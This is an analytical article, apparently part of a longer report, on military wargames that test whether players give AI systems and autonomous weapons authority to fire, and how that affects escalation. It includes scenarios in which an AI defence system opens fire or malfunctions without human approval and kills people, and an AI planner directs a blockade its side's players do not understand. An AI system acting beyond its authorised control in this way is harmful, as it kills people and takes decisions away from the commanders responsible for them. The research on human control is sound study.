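At 95 percent accuracy, the system raises 28 alarms, 19 correct and 9 false. On auto-fire, each false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless vessel or aircraft, unless another order restrains the system. With a human in the loop, the system sends a request to fire, which an officer can refuse. At 70 percent accuracy, almost four in five alarms are false, so auto-fire seems very hard to recommend near a fleet of fishing boats.

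These numbers make the lack of a clear accuracy effect more puzzling. Expected errors fall from 60 at the bottom of the low accuracy range to 2 at the top of the high range. Teams that judged auto-fire mainly by its likely mistakes should have responded strongly to that difference, and a study of 48 teams can detect a strong response. Perhaps the players never calculated the expected errors, or perhaps they decided on other grounds, such as a conviction that a person must decide before Americans fire on the forces of another nuclear power. Hardly any team may have chosen auto-fire at either level of accuracy, which would leave little room for a difference. The missing counts would help separate these explanations, because a strong objection in principle would show up as very few choices of auto-fire even at 99 percent.

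Players also had no error rate for the crew. Tired, overloaded sailors make mistakes too. Without knowing how often, a team can only compare the AI with perfection and can't tell whether 95 percent is better or worse than the crew would manage.

Assuming that errors are independent probably makes them look more evenly spread than they would be. A system that mistakes one type of fishing boat for an attack craft is likely to do so whenever that type appears. Some days would pass without errors and others would bring several, so the chance of at least one error could fall while the average number stayed the same. A commander might prefer scattered mistakes to five wrongful shots in an afternoon, because the other side would struggle to see those five as an accident.

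### When the AI system opens fire

The game's second move is the same for every team, whatever the team recommended in the first. The president has decided to use the AI system. After three days, a US destroyer that is part of the system opens fire on militia vessels near the strike group and causes heavy Chinese casualties. Chinese social media users honour the dead fishermen as heroes and demand punishment for the United States. America's allies stay silent, waiting to see how Washington responds.

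Each team then faces one of two scenarios for China's behavior, again assigned at random. In the first, US intelligence reports that Xi Jinping has told a secret meeting that the time is right to take Taiwan. Beijing declares the seas around the island its internal waters and moves to control all flights in and out. In the second, Beijing condemns the attack and announces live-fire exercises, but also calls for calm. The militia and coast guard leave the area around the strike group, and US intelligence sees no new deployments.

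Teams choose their response from a list of military, economic, diplomatic and intelligence options. China's posture had a significant effect on what the human teams chose, even though the AI system's accuracy and the crew's training had not. The players evidently read the briefings and reacted to them, at least when the news concerned the opponent's intentions. This makes it less likely that they ignored the accuracy figure through inattention, although the comparison is imperfect because the second move offers different options.

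The fixed script is useful for research because every team responds to the same disaster. But no team experiences the results of its own decision. Players who insisted on human approval see the same deaths as those who recommended auto-fire. The list of responses also contains no setting for the AI's firing authority, so it cannot record an attempt to take back control.

### A session played from China's side

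The clearest published statement of what groups chose comes from Keating (2026), a journalist who played in a Hoover session in Washington in autumn 2025 and described it in the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The other players were congressional-style policy staff from both parties and China specialists. They played the vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and advised Xi instead of an American president.

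The scenario mirrored the one the 48 teams played. With American and allied ships closing in, a Chinese naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of all the ships in the region. The system might save seconds during an attack, but it had never been used in combat and had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. After what Keating calls a tense discussion, his group recommended using it with a human in the loop.

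All the other groups made the same choice, and Keating writes that the decision held "no matter how dangerously the crisis escalated". The players seem to have wanted the machine's help but would not give it authority to engage targets, even after hearing that events were moving too fast for commanders to follow. The result is also consistent with few of the 48 teams having chosen auto-fire, but it cannot confirm this.

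Keating's article does not give the number of groups or explain how they came to reconsider the setting as the crisis grew, so it is hard to judge how strong the session's evidence is. In the American version, teams choose firing orders from a list once and never see the list again. If the Washington session worked the same way, "held" might mean only that nobody asked to change the setting.

Americans playing Chinese officers may reproduce their own caution or act out a belief that Beijing likes to keep tight control of its forces. Real members of the Central Military Commission might choose differently for reasons that no one in the room considered. The players were also comfortable and in no danger, although the same is true of many officials who would write such an order in a real crisis.

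The session still ended with the AI system malfunctioning a few days after the recommendation. It fired on a US vessel and killed American service members. This failure differs from the errors in the table above. An officer can refuse to approve a target that the system has misidentified, but approval offers no protection if the system fires without waiting for it. To guard against both, a group would have to leave the system switched off or make it physically unable to fire without a human action. Otherwise, it would have to accept the risk. The accuracy figure that players receive doesn't measure how likely this kind of malfunction is.

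Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, has run games about AI and escalation for several years, with players representing both sides. She told Keating that the scenario had lately begun to feel less like science fiction. Players in 2025 had seen more of military AI than players in 2023, which could have made them more comfortable with it or more wary. Combining sessions from different years would hide such a change. No other published account of the game appears to report what human groups chose for the AI system.

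### The George Mason version

George Mason University's National Security Institute adapted the Stanford scenario for a game it co-hosted with the university's Mercatus Center in December 2023. Jaffer and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Instinct*, describe one human team of nine, which included a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, a retired ambassador and several former government lawyers. Jaffer, the institute's founder and a co-author of the report, chaired the team as deputy national security adviser. The game had three turns, each with about 30 minutes for discussion and 10 for filling in forms.

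The crisis again begins with a US destroyer, here called the USS Barry, that has lost power with Chinese ships around it. This version has no AI defence system, either in the list of possible responses or in the team's orders. The list runs from diplomacy to a strategic nuclear strike, and its only general instructions about defensive fire are to shoot when fired upon or not to return fire. The team could not have chosen auto-fire, so its failure to mention it doesn't count as a refusal.

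The team predelegated the use of lethal force to a human subordinate, the strike group's commander, who could use it if necessary to reach the Barry and in self-defence. The commander had to try non-lethal means first, including cyber operations, and use as little force as the task allowed. A machine under the same order would have to work out what counted as necessary and whether the non-lethal means had failed, and nothing in the game shows whether these players would have trusted one to do so.

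The team was willing to take risks. Over the three turns, it threatened force, ordered a cyber operation against Chinese military capabilities, imposed sweeping sanctions and directed the navy to escort merchant ships through the strait if China kept blocking it. A player can take such risks and still insist that a human approve each shot, because the stakes are so high. Jaffer and Jones therefore give evidence of how one experienced team handled a crisis, but none about giving engagement authority to an AI system.

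In some respects, the format would have suited that question better than Stanford's. At each turn, teams used the group form to report which of their earlier actions they wanted to stop, pause or reverse, and whether they wanted to update the strike group's rules of engagement. If the menu had included the AI system, a team could have chosen auto-fire in the first turn and cancelled it in the second, and the form would have recorded both decisions. George Mason staff also played China in person and responded to what the American team did, so they could have reacted to a change in the firing setting.

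## What happens when both sides can loosen their machines?

The teams in the Stanford game could not provoke China by choosing auto-fire, because China's moves followed a script. In a RAND Corporation wargame, opposing players had autonomous weapons and could change how freely those weapons operated as the conflict developed. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, reports that players used these settings to signal resolve and commitment. It also reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which someone acts deliberately but does not intend the act to escalate the conflict.

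Both findings come from the same game, but the first is easier to accept than the second because the moves that led to the first deaths had little to do with the only weapon players clearly set to fire by itself.

### The scenario and the forces

Wong, the lead author, described the scenario in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the scenario, China is the dominant power in the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and everyone has autonomous systems and artificial intelligence. The researchers wanted to know whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if the countries make decisions at that speed.

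Junichi Fukuda wrote the fullest public summary of the game for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation in December 2020. In the game, China left many battlefield decisions to AI, but its forces had modernised slowly and still put a lot of people at risk. The United States and Japan had people make most decisions and relied more on uncrewed systems.

Some of China's AI was software for planning and advice, including a centralised decision-support system called Laoshi. Software that recommends a blockade has no engagement authority, but a commander who follows its advice without understanding the reasons gives up a good deal of control over the course of the conflict. The RAND game involved both kinds of delegation, with different consequences.

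Neither RAND's summary of the report nor Fukuda's account gives the number of players or turns, the full list of autonomy settings, or the rules umpires used to decide what the machines did. The only setting Fukuda names is full autonomy for the missile defences on American and Japanese warships.

### From a cyberattack to a missile attack

China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi. The attack achieved little because China's carriers were not very modern.

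Japan and the United States then held large joint exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. During the exercises, which were meant to demonstrate what their ships' missile defences could do, they set those defences to full autonomy. This is the first loosening in Fukuda's account and the only explicit one. It did not follow an attack on the ships, and China only watched the exercises.

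China responded by putting pressure on Japan elsewhere. Its AI directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move bewildered the American side, which saw no point in it, and the blockade failed.

China then escalated to unrestricted submarine operations, a term that normally means attacking merchant ships without warning. It used AI and ship-launched drones to stop Japanese civilian vessels from leaving port, and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

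When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down uncrewed autonomous aircraft taking part in the search. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game.

China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets around the Senkakus. The ships' missile defences responded, but the fleets still suffered damage and casualties and withdrew beyond the range of China's missiles. China declared victory. The game stopped there, although the American side said it would otherwise have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

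Fukuda mentions no player tightening a setting, even after the exercises or the first deaths. But he compresses a long game into a few moves, so a player may have tightened one without his recording it.

### Settings as a signal of resolve

The exercises around the Senkakus fit RAND's finding about signals well. Giving the missile defences full autonomy let the allies show, without firing at anyone, that they were ready to fight.

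Missile defence was also a low-risk way to send this message. A ship's defences shoot at things that approach the ship, so the setting would make little difference unless China launched something. The main danger was a mistake, and Fukuda notes that an air defence system might misidentify a civilian aircraft and shoot it down. Letting a weapon search for and attack Chinese ships by itself would have been a much riskier signal.

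The RAND players loosened their missile defences before anyone had attacked the ships, so their motive was different from the one the Stanford briefing suggests, which is to help crews who cannot keep up. An analyst counting teams that delegated because attackers outpaced the crew should therefore leave this decision out, even though a faster defence might have been useful later.

The signal may have been meant for an ally as well as an opponent. RAND reports that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment, which matters to a country like Japan that relies on American protection. If the United States sends drones instead of sailors, Japan may want other evidence that the Americans would fight, and a defence system already free to fire could provide some. This is a possible reading of "commitment" in RAND's finding, but it's not clear that the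 players reasoned this way.

It is also unclear whether the signal worked. China may have watched the exercises because the display deterred it, because it considered missile defences harmless, or because its players did not think the setting mattered much. It next moved against a port instead of the warships. Perhaps the allies protected their fleet for a while and diverted the pressure to civilian shipping.

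Burgess Laird, who co-wrote the report, describes a different danger in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). He argues that autonomous weapons could mistake a signal of resolve for preparation for an imminent attack, or might treat an opponent's restraint as a chance to attack. His argument concerns future conflicts between the United States and Russia. China's reaction to the exercises was not an example of the first problem.

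### What people chose and what the machines did

The events that led to the missile attack began with the blockade. At each step, it matters whether a player made the decision or had left it to a machine.

| Event | Who or what decided | Human deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade of one port | China's AI directed the destroyer | None reported |
| Sinking of the cargo ship | China adopted the campaign and used AI in it; it is unclear who or what authorised the attack | None; the ship was uncrewed |
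| Shooting down of the search aircraft | Unclear | None; the aircraft were uncrewed |
| Sinking of the submarine | Japan and the United States decided to respond with force | The first in the game |
| Missile attack on the fleets | China retaliated; it is unclear how much its AI decided | Further casualties |

The allied missile defences enter this sequence only at the end, when they tried to protect the ships, so giving them full autonomy did not start the shooting. Even if they had required human approval throughout, China could still have blockaded the port, sunk the cargo ship and shot down the aircraft.

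China's decision to delegate contributed more to the escalation. Its side let AI direct operations, and the AI ordered a blockade that the Americans did not understand. But China's side mostly delegated planning. That may have led to machines choosing targets during the submarine campaign, although Fukuda does not say so. The game is therefore better evidence of the danger of letting AI direct a campaign than of letting it fire.

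The term "inadvertent" fits some of these events better than others. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) distinguishes inadvertent escalation from accidental escalation, in which a state commits an escalatory act it did not intend. The destroyer's attack on the militia in the Stanford game is closer to an accident, since nobody in Washington ordered it. The RAND game fits the term better, because China meant to stop Japanese shipping and probably thought attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. It apparently did not realise that the allies would respond by killing a submarine's crew.

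The sinking of the submarine is harder to classify. The allies knowingly raised the level of violence because they had lost patience. They may not have expected a full-scale missile attack in return, which would make that consequence inadvertent, but no machine had forced them to sink a crewed vessel.

### Did speed cause the escalation?

If both sides let their machines fire without approval, a conflict could escalate before either side understands what is happening. In a hypothetical encounter between two warships, each ship's machine can answer a hostile act in two seconds, but each captain needs 30 seconds to understand what has happened. The machines can therefore make 15 moves between them before either captain has understood the first.

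Now suppose that one of the ships requires an officer to approve each reply, which takes 30 seconds. A move by each side now takes 32 seconds in total. The delay also gives the other ship's captain 30 seconds to think, and that captain can stop the machine before its next move.

This works only if the faster ship waits for a reply. If its machine keeps firing, the cautious ship may take several hits before its officer has approved a single shot. Laird argues that fear of losing to faster machines could make a country strike first in a crisis or escalate during a war. The machines' speed could then cause escalation even if they never exchanged fire, because people would be reacting to what they thought the machines might do.

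Either process is hard to find in the order of play. The United States and Japan kept most decisions with people, which should have slowed any exchange that depended on their replies. Blockades and submarine hunts also tend to last for days or weeks. China attacked the fleets in retaliation for the submarine, and nothing in Fukuda's account suggests China was trying to strike before a faster opponent could.

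Fukuda puts more weight on two other causes: people did not understand why the machines behaved as they did, and players were less reluctant to attack something with nobody aboard. Wong said that the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". The escalation could have surprised people at any speed, but they may have been unable to manage the machines because events moved too fast.

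RAND states that speed led to inadvertent escalation in the game, so its researchers presumably saw something that a short summary leaves out. For example, the submarine campaign could have included a quick series of machine decisions that Fukuda reports as a single move. But the main sequence of events better supports the claim that people misread a strategy directed by AI than the claim that the machines acted too quickly for people to keep up.

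### Attacks on crewed and uncrewed targets

Wong and her colleagues had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone noticing or caring. That changed with the first human deaths, which Wong said "really raised the temperature" and made the game different from then on.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) also supports the distinction. National security professionals played through crises in which the opponent had shot down either a drone or an aircraft with people aboard, and they showed more restraint after losing a drone. Because the study compared versions of the same crisis, its result is stronger evidence than a similar observation from one game.

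Letting machines fire only at other machines would not have prevented the escalation in the RAND game, though a commander might conclude that this limit is safe. It would be simple to write into a predelegation order, and at first it would make mistakes less serious. But the cargo ship and the search aircraft were both uncrewed, so attacks on them by a machine would have been within the limit. People then decided that these attacks justified sinking a submarine.

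Countries also have no settled view of how serious an attack on an uncrewed system is. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* gives the example of an American underwater drone that China captured in 2016. China called the drone a hazard to navigation, while the United States called the capture unlawful. CNA concludes that uncrewed systems can make states more willing to escalate on purpose, because no personnel are directly at risk, and can also lead states to cross a threshold unknowingly. Both kinds of escalation could have happened in the submarine campaign.

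The RAND report developed this into a comparison of whether humans or machines make the decisions and whether humans or machines are physically present on the battlefield, as Fukuda describes. The game covered two of the four possible combinations.

| | Mostly people on the battlefield | Mostly machines on the battlefield |
|---|---|---|
| **People make most decisions** | Neither side | Japan and the United States: escalation less likely, miscalculation less costly |
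| **Machines make most decisions** | China: escalation very likely, miscalculation more costly | Neither side |

The reasoning is that people have a chance to notice a mistake before acting on it, and that a country that loses only machines has less reason to retaliate. But the allied approach let China choose when to escalate, and Japan and the United States spent much of the game reacting. If this is generally true, each side in a real crisis would have a reason to loosen its own machines, even if both would be safer keeping people in charge.

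The game can't establish that effect, because the sides differed in more than their use of machines. China was the dominant power and opened by announcing that it would impose its will, while the allies were trying to stop it. A country trying to change the existing situation often has the initiative whatever equipment it uses. Researchers could test whether delegation gave China the advantage by replaying the scenario with the approaches reversed, so that China kept people in charge and the allies let AI direct operations.

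### Would the conflict have escalated anyway?

RAND calls its report exploratory and recommends wargaming more scenarios. RAND, Wong and Fukuda all refer to a single game, and none mentions a version without autonomous systems.

If players said they chose a setting to show resolve, one game is enough to show that at least some people will use autonomy to signal, but it can't show how common this is.

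The RAND result comes from a single game, so it is compatible with almost any underlying rate of escalation. If only one in twenty similar games escalated, a researcher who ran one game would have a 5 percent chance of seeing escalation. Even a high rate would not show that autonomy caused the escalation unless it were compared with the rate in games without autonomy, because the same countries might have fought anyway.

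Players in another game about the region did so. *Slaughter in the East China Sea* (Peck, 2020) describes a game by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, in which Chinese troops seize a Japanese island in 2030. American forces have orders to support Japan while trying to avoid combat with China, but they can't intervene without exchanging fire with Chinese forces. The conflict begins with an invasion, so it starts out more severe than the one in RAND's game.

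The American players might have been just as bewildered by the Chinese blockade if a human commander, rather than an AI, had sent one destroyer to one port. An article from the US National Defense University's press, NDU Press (2023), says that a fuller understanding of how the United States and China can send each other effective deterrent signals "remains elusive". Knowing that an AI had chosen the move could have confused the players more, or it could have led them to dismiss the move as a software error and stay calm. Running the game again with a Chinese admiral ordering the same blockade would help distinguish between these possibilities.

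The umpires' assumptions could also have influenced the outcome. The weapons in a game set in the future do not exist yet, so somebody has to decide how they behave. If the umpires assume that an AI planner will propose strange operations without explanation, opposing players will probably misunderstand those operations. If they assume that it proposes familiar moves and can explain them, there may be no misunderstanding. Either way, the game would partly reproduce what its designers already believed about AI.

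Who or what produced a move matters most for the single-ship blockade. If a player on the Chinese side invented it as something an AI might do, it is evidence of how people imagine AI. If it came from a rule or an umpire, its value as evidence depends on why the designers thought a machine would behave that way. In either case, it would not measure how a real military AI would act. Still, the researchers had considered a harmless war between robots possible, so they did not set up the game with only one outcome in mind.

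A game's set-up can affect its outcome. In the game that War on the Rocks described, the AI models used nuclear weapons only in the version that gave one side an explicit goal. The Chinese side in RAND's game also began with an ambitious goal, which could have encouraged it to keep pressing after the blockade failed, whatever settings its weapons were on.

Testing the alternatives would take more games, but a feasible number. Suppose researchers ran ten games in which players could adjust their weapons' autonomy and ten in which people had to approve every firing. If people died in nine of the first ten games and three of the second ten, the difference would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02, Fisher's exact test). Nine against four would narrowly miss the usual threshold (p ≈ 0.06).

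The think tank CSIS ran crisis simulations in early 2023 for its study *Algorithmic Stability*. The players each had at least ten years of national security experience, and CSIS randomly varied what they knew about how far a rival great power had adopted AI. A similar study could vary whether players could change their own firing settings and whether the other side could see the change.

### Other games with two sides

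A game can have two sides and autonomous weapons without testing delegation. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game for battles between American and opposing forces at company level, usually a hundred or more soldiers. They changed its rules and combat statistics to add remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. They wanted to compare how the vehicles performed, and such a comparison treats autonomy as a feature of the equipment, so a player who moves an autonomous vehicle has not necessarily decided to give it authority to fire.

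The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), about a game between an American and a Chinese side over Taiwan, has the same problem. It examined long-range underwater drones and found them promising for surveillance before a conflict, dealing with mines and swarming attacks at narrow passages, but vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. The Atlantic Council judged that large numbers of them would be useful but not decisive. These findings help a navy decide whether to buy the drones, but they do not show whether a commander would let one choose and attack a ship, or how China would respond to that decision.

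Neither game confirms or contradicts what RAND's players did with their settings. In the Hoover session in Washington, every group kept a human in the loop, but the groups faced a different decision from RAND's players. They were deciding whether to trust an untested system in a scripted crisis, while RAND's players had opponents who could react to a show of resolve.

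## Do players delegate when they may lose communications?

RAND's players loosened human control over missile defences that had a crew beside them. If a commander loses contact with a weapon that has no crew beside it, nobody can approve its shots or stop it. The largest game about such a loss concerns nuclear weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes how 580 players in 115 teams responded to cyber threats against the systems that carry launch orders. Some teams gave launch authority to lower commanders, and some may have wanted to give it to machines, but the article does not report how many did either. Two other games featured conventional weapons that might have to work without a communications link, but neither appears to have let players decide what those weapons could do on their own.

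### What a weapon can do without a link

Suppose the captain in the strait also has an armed uncrewed boat patrolling 20 miles away. If attackers come too quickly for an officer to approve each shot, the captain can put the officer on the loop. If the link breaks, this middle setting no longer works, because the boat can't receive an order to stop. The boat then has to hold fire, return to the ship or act on authority the captain gave it earlier.

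The captain also has to decide sooner, because the setting can't be changed once the link has failed. Against a fast attack, a captain can wait for the first boats to appear and then loosen the setting. A captain who never considers what the machine should do without a link will get whatever response the manufacturer programmed.

Links often fail only part of the time, which makes it harder to decide whether to delegate. Suppose jamming leaves the uncrewed boat with a usable signal for one minute in every ten. A suspicious vessel stays in view of the boat's camera for three minutes, and the officer needs 30 seconds of contact to judge it. The officer could judge about 30 percent of vessels. If the boat needed the officer's approval to fire, it would have to let the other 70 percent pass, including any attackers.

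An enemy who knows what the boat does when it loses its link can exploit that rule. If the boat goes home, the enemy can clear the area by jamming the link. If it instead starts choosing its own targets, jamming or a broken aerial can leave it doing so among fishing vessels. The example directive for the ship was cautious, ending the system's authority when the officer's stop control failed.

Nuclear planners call this problem the "always-never" criteria. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* explains that nuclear weapons must always be ready when legitimate leaders order their use, and that nobody must ever be able to use them by accident or without authority. Keeping weapons ready to launch immediately, or letting a machine trigger them, helps meet the first requirement but makes inadvertent use more likely.

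### The nuclear command game

Jacquelyn Schneider, who now runs the Hoover games, and two colleagues from the US Naval War College held the nuclear game at twelve events between 2018 and 2020. The venues included the college, Sandia National Laboratories, and sites in Norway and Argentina. Of the players, 71 percent were American and about one in six had nuclear expertise.

Each team of four to six players formed the cabinet of "Our State" and divided up roles such as head of state and minister of defence. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength, "Other State", stirs up an uprising in a border region, sends in security forces, declares the region its own and threatens to defend its claim by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers being the first to use them. Playing both took about three hours. Some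 events used only the first scenario, so only 97 teams played the second.

Schneider and colleagues randomly varied whether teams had a "vulnerability" and whether they had an "exploit". Teams with the vulnerability learned that Other State had found a way into their nuclear command system, the network that connects leaders to their nuclear forces. A cyberattack would probably stop them from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time, and it was unclear how to fix the weakness. Teams with the exploit had the same kind of access to Other State's system.

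| Treatment | Teams in scenario 1 | Teams in scenario 2 | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Nuclear attack, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability and exploit | 30 | 26 | 38% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 27 | 24 | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 30 | 23 | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28 | 24 | 28% | 0% |

The designers deliberately made the threat extreme, reasoning that if even this had little effect on players, a weaker threat would probably have none. They acknowledge that such a powerful attack is unlikely unless a state has a highly centralised command system with very few backups. Any delegation in the game was therefore a response to something close to the worst case.

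### How many teams delegated?

Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" dealt with the vulnerability by predelegating nuclear use to lower levels of command or even automating it. They give no number or percentage for any of the four treatments. This is a serious gap, because one of their hypotheses was that vulnerable teams would predelegate and automate more often than the others.

Part of the difficulty comes from the form on which teams recorded their decisions, which *Hacking Nuclear Stability* reproduces. It has sixteen boxes, from diplomacy to nuclear attack, but none for predelegation or automation. A team that wanted either had to think of it and write it into the description of its plan. Each written case is therefore good evidence that the idea occurs to people without prompting, but counting these cases would probably underestimate how many teams would accept delegation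 if someone offered it.

Offering an option on the form can strongly affect whether teams choose it. One of the other boxes, for example, was for a cyberattack on the opponent's nuclear command system. In the second scenario, a little over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included this attack in their plans, although their briefing had told them they had no access to that system. Many teams might also have ticked a box marked "predelegate launch authority" if the form had included one.

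The article quotes the plans of four teams that delegated or seem to have intended to. Three had only the vulnerability and one had both treatments. The four make up about 7 percent of the 60 teams that had the vulnerability, a figure best treated as a minimum.

A proper count of the teams that delegated should be possible, because the replication files are public. The researchers have already read through the written plans for another purpose, and found 43 teams that discussed attacks on the opponent's nuclear forces in the second scenario. The sample is also large enough to detect a fairly big effect. If 12 of the 60 vulnerable teams had delegated, compared with 3 of the other 55, the difference would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03, Fisher's exact test).

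The other 55 teams are needed as a baseline, because an invasion by a nuclear-armed neighbour is a reason to predelegate even if the command system works perfectly.

### Lower commanders or machines?

Schneider and colleagues treat the plans as evidence that players were willing to remove the human from the loop. This may be right for some teams, but the wording of most plans leaves it unclear whether a person or a machine would make the decision.

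| Treatment and scenario | What the team planned | Who would decide to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Both treatments, scenario 1 | Lower-level commanders retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system | People |
| Vulnerability only, scenario 2 | Every nuclear site, including submarines, may retaliate after a nuclear attack or if the war is lost | Probably the crews |
| Vulnerability only, scenario 2 | Emphasise "dead hand orders" to the nuclear forces | Unclear |
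| Vulnerability only, scenario 2 | Disable the command system to bring it "to an autonomous level" | Unclear |

One player on a vulnerable team wrote in a survey that the threat encouraged "devolution and autonomy of nuclear command", as well as a move away from digital systems. "Autonomy" can mean that a machine acts without a person, or that a commander acts without headquarters. This player wanted fewer computers in nuclear command, so probably did not mean that a computer should decide on a launch.

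"Dead hand" is ambiguous too. The name comes from a Soviet system. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and its link to the leadership had failed, the system would automatically transfer launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, who would still have to order the launch. A team that wrote about dead hand orders may have meant this arrangement, a fully automatic launch, or standing instructions to submarine captains.

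The game is therefore stronger evidence that people will predelegate to people than that they will delegate to machines. The difference matters most when something unexpected happens. A submarine captain who hears nothing from headquarters can suspect a broken radio and look for other signs of war, whereas a machine can check only the conditions someone has written for it.

Some of the teams' conditions would be dangerous in either case. The first plan in the table allowed a nuclear launch after a successful attack on the command system, even if nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. An officer who mistook a technical fault for such an attack could start a nuclear war. The second plan allowed a launch if the war was lost, which a submarine crew out of contact might have no way to know. To automate that condition, somebody would have to define defeat in terms a sensor could detect.

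Teams delegated mainly to keep retaliation possible after a cyberattack. Some also hoped that delegating would deter the attack, since Other State would gain little by cutting off the leaders if somebody else could still launch. Two of the four plans included telling Other State about the arrangement. The game had no live opponent and no umpire to work out the consequences, so these teams never learned whether the warning would have helped.

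### Other responses to a threatened link

Delegation does not seem to have been the typical response. In the teams with only the vulnerability, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the weakness made them more restrained about using nuclear weapons. These teams were no more likely to go on nuclear alert in the first scenario than teams with neither treatment, and in the second they were the least likely of any group to do so. If the risk of losing communications generally led players to loosen their control over nuclear forces, these teams should have gone on alert more often.

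A cabinet that is reluctant to use nuclear weapons first may still predelegate authority over them, to be certain that somebody can retaliate. Other players seem to have accepted that their weapons might not work. One explained the decision not to use them by writing, "we didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit".

In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Schneider recalls that uncertainty about cyberattacks made players in her games confused, anxious and slower to act. This baffled her because she had expected such uncertainty to be the main route to war. If the same is true of conventional forces, a commander who fears losing contact with a weapon may keep it at home. A game that counts only the weapons players send out would not record that decision.

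Many vulnerable teams planned to repair the system or show that it was resilient, even though their briefing gave them no way to do either. Some of those that also had an exploit attacked first. One team, which assumed that Other State had already compromised its command system, planned a cyberattack on the opponent's system to buy time. In the second scenario, 92 percent of teams with both the vulnerability and the exploit used their exploit, compared with 82 percent of those with only the exploit.

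Repair is a more realistic option outside the game, where engineers can work on the network before a crisis. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the effect of a cyberattack depends heavily on how a network is arranged. A network with a few large hubs and few connections is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can disable much of it. A network with many small hubs and many connections is harder to disable, but it costs more and makes access harder to control. She also warns that cyber threats may push states towards predelegation and high alert, both of which increase the risk of accidental nuclear use.

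In the interview, she suggests a compromise. Leaders who want to trust only a few people with nuclear command could keep few hubs but connect them in several ways, such as by satellite and line-of-sight radio. The captain in the strait could similarly give the uncrewed boat a second type of radio, which would be a smaller step than letting the boat choose its own targets. But if the enemy could jam both radios, this would only postpone the decision.

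### What carries over to conventional weapons

A captain with an uncrewed boat and a cabinet with nuclear submarines both fear that an opponent will cut their communications. Players in the nuclear game thought of predelegation without a prompt, so naval officers facing jamming would probably think of it too. Schneider and colleagues did not publish how often players chose it, and the share among naval officers might differ for several reasons.

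The most important difference is who receives the authority. On a nuclear submarine, a cabinet can predelegate to an officer it has trained and vetted, but the uncrewed boat has no officer aboard. A captain who would trust another officer to act alone might not trust the boat to do the same. A crewed warship that loses its link is closer to the nuclear case. In RAND's game about Asia, for example, the broken link cut the Chinese carrier off from its AI planning software and left people with more of the decisions.

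The stakes of a nuclear launch could make players more or less willing to delegate. A mistaken launch would be catastrophic, which should make them less willing than they would be with a gun. But failing to retaliate also seems catastrophic to a cabinet that relies on the threat of retaliation for its safety. A captain loses much less if a patrol boat holds fire for an hour, at least while no one is attacking the ship.

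The trigger also differs. A nuclear explosion is rare and hard to mistake for anything else, so a team that writes "retaliate after a nuclear attack" knows roughly what it has authorised. An uncrewed boat in a busy strait would have to distinguish attackers from fishing vessels many times a day, so the nuclear game may make delegation look easier than it would be at sea.

### Aquatic Tiger

In the Atlantic Council's two-day Taiwan game in November 2025, underwater drones would be out of contact for much of their mission because they had to stay submerged and avoid detection as they approached their targets. The designers therefore assumed that an AI system would control the drones, following a plan made before launch, and that operators would recover much of the data only after the mission.

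During the game, American drones swarmed Chinese surface vessels in the Luzon Strait, south of Taiwan, and sank some of them. The Atlantic Council acknowledges that the game did not explore how anyone would authorise individual autonomous attacks. The game's designers had fixed the drones' autonomy in advance, so the sinkings reflect how the designers and umpires expected such weapons to perform and do not show whether players would delegate firing to them.

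The American team sent drones into the northern end of the Taiwan Strait because it did not want to risk its few attack submarines there. A team can make that choice without trusting a drone to recognise a warship. The players may have assumed that somebody had approved the attacks, or they may have thought of the drones as mobile mines, a comparison the team's leader makes in the report.

Players who did have to decide would have had good reasons to hesitate. The drone's mast rises only about a metre above the water, so the swells of one to two metres common in the open ocean would often block its view, and it would struggle to identify a vessel more than a few nautical miles away. Microphones on a single drone also measure a sound's direction poorly, so drones in a swarm would need to share their readings to reduce errors. A swarm that can attack without its operators might therefore still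 depend on good communications between its drones.

The Atlantic Council adds that current US restrictions on autonomous lethal attacks might be hard to satisfy without a link between the drone and the person authorised to release its weapon. Hiring a contractor to operate the drone might not solve this. Directive 3000.09 is too vague to settle whether judgement exercised before launch would be enough. A team that wanted to use these drones lawfully would have had to consider that question, and its discussion would have been useful evidence.

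Albacore, a company that develops autonomous underwater vehicles, funded the project and gave technical advice, though its staff did not help write the report. Its commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about how useful the drones appeared. That interest matters less for delegation, because the game produced no result on it.

### RAND's tactical experiment

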